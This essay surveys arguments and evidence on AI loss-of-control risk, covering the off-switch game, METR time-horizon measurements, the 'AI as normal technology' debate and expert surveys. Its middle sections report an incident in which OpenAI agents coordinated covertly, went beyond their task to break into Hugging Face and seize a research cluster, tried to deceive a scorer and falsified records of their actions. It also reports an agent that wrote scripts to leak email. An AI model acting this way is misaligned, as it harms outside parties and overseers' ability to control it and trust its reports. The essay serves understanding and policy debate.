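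The calculation assumes that the score gives no weight to obedience, and a different design can reverse the result. In "The Off-Switch Game", Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley analysed a machine that is unsure whether its planned action would help. If U is the action's value to a person, acting at once has an expected value of E[U], the average over the possibilities. Switching itself off has a value of zero. Waiting and letting the person decide has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower than the other two. For an action with an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 20 units of harm, acting at once is worth 4 and waiting is worth 8, so the machine has good reason to leave its switch alone. The proof assumes that the person judges correctly and that the machine stays uncertain, and developers don't know how to guarantee either with today's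 systems. Still, it shows that resistance to shutdown follows from some objectives and not from intelligence itself.

Yann LeCun rejects this part of the case. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI risk into their component claims, reports his view that the desire to dominate is hardwired into social species. He sees no significant incentive for people to build that desire into machines, and good reasons to make machines submissive. This is an answer to anyone who imagines an ambitious computer, but it doesn't apply to the agent in the arithmetic above, which has no desire to dominate anyone. His point about incentives is stronger, because companies lose customers when agents ignore instructions. But customers also want agents that persist, which can conflict with following instructions.

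A problem with advanced AI could become a catastrophe if it cannot be reversed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that people can never regain control of a superintelligent system once it is activated with the wrong goals. Bostrom argues that this is because the system would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control over such a system to a "perpetual safety machine", which suggests that it is as hopeless as perpetual motion.

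A capable system's error would be irreversible only if the system also had, or could get, enough access to computers, money or people to resist correction. LeCun thinks pessimists wrongly imagine a single event in which one machine takes over. He expects a series of slightly smarter systems, along with personal AI assistants that would block manipulative AI as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Gradual progress would give people a chance to correct each system's visible faults before the next one arrived, but it would help much less if later systems hid the faults that earlier ones had shown.

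Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, wrote with Hinton and others in *Science* in 2024 that societies should prepare for the largest AI risks well before they materialise. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but they can't do so if nobody can recover from the first serious one. But people could use the same argument to demand early action against any imagined disaster. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk", about as likely as an alien landing, and that people fear it because of science fiction. He thinks biological warfare and possibly nuclear war are real risks of this kind.

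Kaplan is right that a catastrophe doesn't deserve attention merely because someone can describe it, so the demand for early work must rest on evidence for the other premises. His comparison fails because researchers can test and observe AI systems but not aliens.

### How these risks differ from faulty software

Police already use face-recognition systems whose mistakes cause wrongful arrests. People who believe advanced AI poses distinctive risks have to explain what risks a more capable system adds. They usually mention four.

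| Feature | Biased or faulty software | Highly capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Repeats the same error until someone finds it | May try another route when someone blocks the first |
| Scale | Applies one error to many people | May run as many copies that share what they find |
| Irreversibility | Can do permanent harm to its victims | Could do harm from which no society recovers |
| Correction afterwards | Stays as it is while engineers repair it | May hide the evidence or work round the repair |

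The harm feared from advanced AI differs from the harm existing technology causes in how much of the world it would cover. Scale alone doesn't separate the two very well, since a biased hiring program can reject a million applicants, and short malicious programs have been spreading across the internet beyond their authors' control since the 1980s. Irreversible harm isn't new either, since a man who spends years in prison because of a faulty match never gets those years back.

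Agency and resistance to correction are more distinctive, and they matter to regulators because most product regulation acts after someone has been injured. A court or agency finds the cause, and the maker pays compensation and repairs the product. This process is too slow for many victims of faulty software, but it can work because the software does nothing to prevent it. It would fail against a system that had altered its own records or copied itself elsewhere before investigators arrived.

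Being distinctive does not make these risks more important than familiar ones. A new kind of danger can be rare and deserve less money than a common one.

### How long systems can work alone

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has produced the best-known evidence on autonomy. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run AI systems on the same tasks. A system's "50% time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the system completes half the time.

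In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

Two months later, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Because the figure is a minimum, it cannot show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

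A time horizon is also easy to misread. An agent with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, which makes it too unreliable to do important work unsupervised. Software tasks also tend to have clear goals and results that a computer can check, which many jobs lack.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used a stricter version of the measure that requires success 80% of the time. It estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. If a government needs two years to write and enforce a rule, a horizon that doubles every four months will double six times in the meantime, from one-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks. With a doubling time of seven months, it would reach about 11 hours. Nobody knows whether either trend will last two years, but the calculation explains why some researchers don't want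 to wait for proof.

These measurements show what systems can do, but not what they tend to do unasked, which a later test by the institute came closer to measuring. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Astra successfully attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was a simulation, and OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks were off. Because the figures count only completed attacks, Astra may have been more willing than Sol to go beyond its instructions, or it may only have been better at finishing the attacks that both models started.

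### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to 12 May. During a training run that day, an agent left a note for other agents in a software service they shared, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Two weeks later, an agent used the same service to reach the internet without permission.

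An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board. Their repairs happened to erase it, OpenAI resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

The tests measured hacking ability by requiring each agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible, because nobody could exploit the flaw in the way the task required.

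At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents had quickly found a shortcut to the hidden codes. But in their recorded reasoning, they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they began looking for ways to deceive it, which led them to break into another company. The scorer made no such check, so the break-in gave them no advantage.

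METR found a good deal of organisation among the agents. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the rest useful information. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had falsified the record of its actions, always on a small scale.

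The agents' reasoning also shows that many of them recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data, so the agents were not all acting on a single plan.

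Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 19 July, 68 days after the first note, an OpenAI security alert led the company to the rest of the activity. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or its products.

METR openly describes the limits of its investigation. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report discloses any removals important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions. The investigation did not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's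 own cluster, so the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

### Loss of control, poor security, or both

A United Nations scientific panel says people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop it, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In July OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for at least eleven days. It could still stop them, and began doing so once it understood what was happening. Russell told a conference in November that the incident was a significant loss of control and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets.

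FAI's *On the Loose* (2026) accepts that the agents had "gone rogue" but points out that their weights, the numbers that make up a model, never left OpenAI's computers. The agents had reached into other people's systems while still running on OpenAI's machines, so Turing's remedy of cutting the power would have worked.

There is plenty of evidence of poor security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI had also left its usual safeguards out of these tests. When it later gave a model the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT's customers get, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. Monitors that read the agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody had switched them on.

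Poor security explains how the agents could get out but not why they tried. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had rewarded the cheating. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. (Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers intend.) METR's investigation independently supports the part about alignment, because it documents what the agents did and the reasons they recorded. Independent support matters here because an AI company might prefer to blame an unsolved scientific problem, which is less embarrassing than negligence.

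The incident was therefore both. Better security would have contained the same agents, and better-aligned agents would have left the same weaknesses alone.

This evidence supports part of the wider case for distinctive risks. The agents worked for days without supervision, and their training had rewarded behaviour nobody intended, as the first two premises predict. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which is a modest example of what Bostrom expected. The evidence doesn't show agents resisting shutdown, since OpenAI describes stopping the tests and doesn't mention any resistance. Nothing irreversible happened either.

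The circumstances were also unusual, because OpenAI had instructed the agents to hack, reduced their safeguards and given many of them tasks with no honest solution. These conditions strongly encouraged hacking, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent would hack while doing something like booking flights. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes that people first described such behaviour as finding ways round safeguards but now cite it as evidence that AI may become hard to control at all, which is a much stronger claim.

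OpenAI has since reported other incidents, including six in one week of the autumn. On 18 November it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and no harm followed. The company suspected that training meant to make models resist malicious instructions had caused the behaviour, but said it was uncertain. If a developer cannot explain why its own agent prepared to leak email, that supports the claim that developers cannot reliably check what a system has learned.

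### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out the main rival to this view. In it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also wrote *AGI is not a milestone*, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They object that both utopians and pessimists treat AI as something like a separate species.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that readers who moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. The view is mainly about what happens after a system becomes capable, so a model's strength or weakness neither confirms nor refutes it.

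They expect that process to be slow. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that the transformation will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks between AI's abilities and its effects. Mounk replied that something on the scale of electricity still seems abnormal in some senses. Their disagreement is partly about a word, but slow change matters a great deal to the argument about risk because it would give people time to find faults and write rules.

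Slow adoption, however, protects people only from harms that depend on adoption, as the July incident showed. Hugging Face had not adopted the agents that attacked it, and OpenAI never intended to sell the model mainly responsible. An AI company runs its newest systems on its own computers long before any customer does.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power also needs some qualification. They had argued that people decide what a capable system may do, but the agents acquired access that nobody had granted. The distinction still partly holds, because OpenAI took the access back, and the agents would probably have acquired much less of it with the company's ordinary safeguards in place. Permissions therefore limit a system's power only as well as security enforces them.

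They recommend policies that favor resilience over prevention. Prevention means keeping dangerous AI from existing or spreading, for instance by restricting who may build it. Resilience means preparing society to withstand failures and recover from them, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws faster. Resilience works no matter who causes the harm. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' abilities soon, and one company's restraint will not limit those models.

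Resilience, however, only works if recovery is possible. If Bostrom is right that people could never regain control of a misaligned superintelligence, prevention is the only option. But strict prevention could needlessly leave powerful technology with a few companies or governments if he is wrong. Which policy a person favors therefore depends heavily on whether they think the loss of control would be irreversible, and the incidents of 2026 provide no direct evidence either way.

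### What the incidents changed

Two months after the attack, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published a long reassessment, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, in which they admit three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could improve in fields such as hacking. These admissions are substantial because their original confidence rested partly on the expectation that companies would have good reasons to keep their systems under control.

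Kapoor and Narayanan still consider the incidents "primarily a security story". They argue that many safety researchers treat any rogue agent as a catastrophe because those researchers assume endless dangers will follow. Kapoor and Narayanan want people to identify particular dangers and build defences against each. They put hacking among the most urgent, because agents can do it from start to finish without human help, and they also mention biological and military risks.

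They think additional money will do more good if companies spend it on control rather than alignment. Control means limiting and monitoring an agent from outside, whatever goals it has learned. They say known methods would have prevented the July attack, but more capable agents will require new ones, so applying 30-year-old security practices won't be enough. They also want laws that make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and standards for how the companies govern themselves.

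The two camps are now much closer on policy than they were in 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with safety researchers that technical and political measures against loss of control are urgent. They disagree about whether control can keep up with capability and whether the world will get enough warning if it doesn't.

OpenAI's findings support Kapoor and Narayanan's faith in control for now, since monitors and ordinary safeguards would probably have stopped the attack. But those monitors work by reading an agent's written reasoning. Safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, and METR found that some agents had already falsified records of their actions. Outside control would then become less reliable as agents became more dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that the right investment can prevent this. Neither side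 has evidence from agents much more capable than today's.

They think events have supported what they call the continuity hypothesis about warnings. Agents misbehaved conspicuously while they were still far from causing serious harm, they were bad at hiding it, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. If this pattern holds, people will see smaller failures before a disastrous one, and acting before there is proof becomes much less urgent.

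There are two reasons for doubt. First, a warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had seen part of the problem more than six weeks before the attack. Second, investigators learn only about the incidents that agents hid badly, so the public record would look the same whether there had been no well-hidden incidents or several. This is not evidence that hidden incidents have occurred, but a record full of clumsy failures is not proof that agents always fail clumsily.

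Other critics object to the very idea that AI is a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay that appeared on LessWrong before the July attack, suggests that the original paper is popular because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it would not make the paper wrong. The essay's call for urgent work on alignment and governance is more persuasive. Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved some way towards that position, though they would put control ahead of alignment.

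Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, rejects the label from nearly the opposite position in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk she gave in a series on critical perspectives on AI in education. Her concern was the rhetorical effect of calling AI "normal". It has some basis, because a school that hears a technology called normal may conclude that it has no choice but to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not draw that conclusion. Narayanan told Mounk that people have a good deal of collective power over how AI changes their professions and democracy. He also counted existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad that people were studying them. The best-known opponent of treating AI as a potential superintelligence thus accepts the risk as a subject for research, but disagrees with the pessimists about how likely it is and what to do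 about it.

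## How AI researchers rate the timing and the risks

Researchers who agree that loss of control deserves study can still disagree enormously about how likely it is. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences for numerical estimates. Its surveys are a main source for the claim that many experts give AI a substantial chance of causing human extinction. They also clearly show a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than by a change of belief.

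### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts ran its best-known survey in October 2023 and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of the people AI Impacts reached, had all published at one of six leading venues. Most of the long-range questions concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

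Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The lowest figure came from a question asking them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The figures were between 41.2% and 51.4% for questions directly about extinction or severe disempowerment, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. One would expect the opposite, because "extremely bad" outcomes include some less severe than extinction and should therefore be more likely.

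The direct questions about extinction also produced inconsistent answers. The median answer was 5% when AI Impacts asked about AI advances in general, but 10% when it asked about people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Different respondents answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The second figure was probably higher because naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine.

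News headlines reduced the survey's findings to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But the survey question covered extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species, so respondents' estimates would also have included the chance that people survive under permanent machine rule.

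Many respondents who were optimistic about HLMI also saw a real chance of disaster. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but that 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This latter group made up about a third of all respondents.

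### Why two dates for nearly the same event differ by 69 years

When AI Impacts combined the forecasts from its 2023 survey, HLMI had a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. The full automation of labour, its term for the point when all human occupations become fully automatable, had a 50% chance by 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job, so full automation should be possible no later than HLMI. Yet respondents in all four surveys put full automation decades later. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) pointed out this gap in the 2016 results and described the two questions as worded to be logically equivalent.

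| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable, not when employers would automate them. Some readers have nonetheless taken the gap for a delay between inventing machines and using them. PYMNTS describes it as a lag between technical feasibility and social change. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that full automation requires economic deployment. (Language models drafted most of their report, which the research organisation RAND published after its staff checked and revised it.) Some respondents may also have thought the question was about adoption, which would explain part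 of the gap.

The order of the questions may also explain part of the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. Respondents considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before they gave a date for the automation of all occupations. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work will probably think of more obstacles than someone who reads the abstract phrase "every task". The HLMI question also told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. The question on occupations did not, so respondents could allow for delays from wars or bans only when forecasting full automation.

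Nobody has established how much each of these differences contributes to the gap, and AI Impacts says the reason for it is unclear. It could find out by asking some respondents the occupation questions in a different order and giving others the same assumption about science.

Even when researchers use the same definition of AGI, their estimates depend on how the question is asked. A surveyor can ask for the year in which the chance of AGI reaches 50%, or name a year and ask for the chance. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects of this kind can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years.

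It would therefore be a mistake to quote 2047 as the date when researchers expect human-level AI, or 2116 as evidence that they think it is a century away. Changes between surveys are more informative, because AI Impacts kept the wording mostly the same. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, so a different mix of respondents could explain some of the 13-year drop in the HLMI date. The five-year drop in 2024 is easier to interpret, because AI Impacts used the same six venues.

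### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts carried out its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%). After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

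The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% the year before. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some respondents gave very high probabilities. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates the change in opinion. People tend to choose round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median that far. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, had already answered at least 10%. That share therefore rose by less than ten percentage points, and possibly by hardly anything.

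Concern has not risen steadily since 2016. That year, researchers' median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence was 5%, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2% from a 2019 survey of 296 researchers.

Low response rates make all these figures uncertain. If a quarter of the people who ignored the 2024 invitation would have given at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, the true share would be about 28% instead of 51%. If worried researchers were more often too busy to respond, the true share would be above 51%. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. These researchers see new systems first, but they have a financial stake in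 them.

Respondents disagreed on what to do about the danger. Asked which pace of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

Many more respondents were concerned about familiar dangers than about AI systems with the wrong goals. Asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 83% answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information such as deepfakes and 77% for the manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with the wrong goals. This is consistent with the answers about extinction, because someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes from day to day.

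The format of a question also affects how prominent a concern extinction seems. Portfolio mentions a separate survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. Asking for a probability brings extinction to the attention of people who might not have raised it in response to an open question, which records only what comes to mind first.

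For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked general-purpose models AI Impacts' general question from 2023, word for word, in more than 3,000 requests. The 10% figure matches the median for human researchers in 2024 but doesn't corroborate it, because models learn from text that people write, including articles about these surveys.

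### A small poll after the incidents of 2026

AI Impacts' respondents answered long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe this century. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. Their combined share is larger than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in 2024, but the questions and samples were different, and 103 people are too few to establish a trend.

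The poll also defined AGI less strictly than AI Impacts defines HLMI. Its AGI had to match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, but not on every task. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of the researchers thought AGI already existed under that definition, and another 24.3% expected it within two years.

### Field's survey and the safety researchers

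Severin Field, then at a research fellowship in Cambridge, emailed 1,090 people to find out why experts disagree so much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports answers from 111 of them, about 10%. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Others were doctoral students, professional contacts and safety researchers from his fellowship.

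He asked them how far they agreed with nine statements, most of them based on objections AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. These figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% of respondents agreed with both statements.

Field set a high standard for AGI, defining it as AI that is better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists. A researcher could consistently expect such a machine only in the distant future and still worry about catastrophic risks, because those can come from systems well short of AGI. For example, the researcher might worry that criminals could use today's models to design a virus.

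The average answers varied by occupation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
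| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups almost agreed about self-preservation but differed far more on whether people could switch off a misbehaving system. Kapoor and Narayanan also disagree with many safety researchers about whether people can stop advanced AI.

The averages in the safety researchers' column appear to come from only seven people, since each equals a whole number divided by seven. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through one AI safety fellowship, and people who think AI is harmless rarely apply for those. The difference between their ratings and other researchers' is so large that it is probably real, but the exact averages are unreliable.

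Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain technical terms. He found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's argument about resources and shutdown, or had only heard of it. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems too capable for people to check directly, and 33% for the alignment problem. Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results contradict this, since 37% knew at least a little about it.

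The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with these terms. Field concludes that better communication about AI safety should begin with its basic concepts. This assumes that learning the arguments makes people more concerned, but concern could instead lead people to learn the arguments, since those who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Sceptics may also find the arguments off-putting and stop reading early.

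Researchers can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% of respondents were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", although it is the textbook name for training a model by reducing its errors on a set of examples, which most of them do. Likewise, some of those who had never heard the phrase "instrumental convergence" may have thought about whether a machine would resist being switched off.

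### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

One-off surveys make it hard to check whether respondents forecast well. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, therefore set up a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute sends monthly questions to computer scientists, economists and other experts, and compares their answers with the public's. It also consults superforecasters, people who have predicted world events unusually well in past tournaments. Many of the questions concern the next few years, so the institute can later score the answers.

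The institute asked the panel about AGI in April and May 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It defined AGI as AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

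The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so an expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. The panel expected a machine limited to non-physical work later than AI Impacts' respondents expected one that could do every task, including physical work. This is surprising because the panel answered more than a year later, when AI systems were more capable. The difference must come from who was asked, how the questions were worded, or both.

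Asking whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists avoids settling what AGI is, but it can cause confusion. In an earlier report, the institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" progress as the best description of what had happened. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% probability. But someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also have answered 23%, while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose it. The institute corrected the wording after a reader pointed out the mistake, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

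In the spring of 2026, the institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. *Bloomberg*, insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, draws on the institute's surveys to conclude that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds remain worryingly high. An earlier tournament run by the institute produced an estimate of about 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. AI Impacts' medians are higher, but they also count permanent disempowerment.

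### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare 24 risks from AI, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to systems that pursue goals of their own. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. They invited 826 people, and 272 from 37 countries contributed over three rounds in late 2025, but only about a fifth of those invited completed the study.

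For each risk, the experts distributed their probabilities for the next five years across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They also named the three risks that concerned them most. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the percentages.

| Place | By expected severity | By share of experts naming it in their top three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
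| 2 | Competitive dynamics | Power centralisation (23.5%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| 4 | Power centralisation | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) |
| 5 | False information | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception and hacking that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. Neither ranking places future dangers clearly above present ones, since false information and cyberattacks are already common. The experts' concerns also varied widely, with each risk among the top three for fewer than 27% of them.

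The experts thought that if organisations and governments carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. They thought five risks would still exceed 10% with reasonable, affordable precautions. Two of those five, environmental harm and the combined risk of inequality and unemployment, don't depend on anyone losing control of AI.

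These probabilities are high partly because the study defined catastrophe broadly. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would more than $100 billion in financial losses, about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Even at a value of $1 million per life, a million deaths would amount to ten times that loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

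The 18 probabilities also cannot be combined into a single figure, as GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions. With each at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if the risks were independent, and 10% if they all described the same catastrophe. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

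The experts specialised in assessing AI risks, so the sample probably over-represents people who consider those risks serious. They are well placed to rank the dangers by severity, but their absolute probabilities warrant more caution.

### The forecasters' record

These surveys are good evidence that expert opinion varies widely and that concern about extreme outcomes extends beyond a few activists. The accuracy of the forecasts is harder to judge, because nobody can check a probability of extinction against past cases. Sarma and colleagues also complain that too few forecasts of any kind in the field have been resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

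Experts have often been too cautious in the forecasts of progress that can be checked. In the tournament that produced the 3% estimate, specialists gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by mid-2025, but it did so. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

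The dates in AI Impacts' surveys also suggest that researchers keep being surprised by how fast AI improves. If a group's forecasts are unbiased, new evidence should move them later about as often as earlier. The HLMI date has moved earlier every time, from 2061 to 2042 over eight years. This is not conclusive, because there have been only three revisions, by partly different groups of people.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's progress about equally well, with a slight, statistically insignificant advantage for those who expected HLMI later. This result doesn't show that people who expect AGI very soon are right. Forecasters who agree about next year's test scores can evidently still disagree by decades about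 when machines will be able to do every task.

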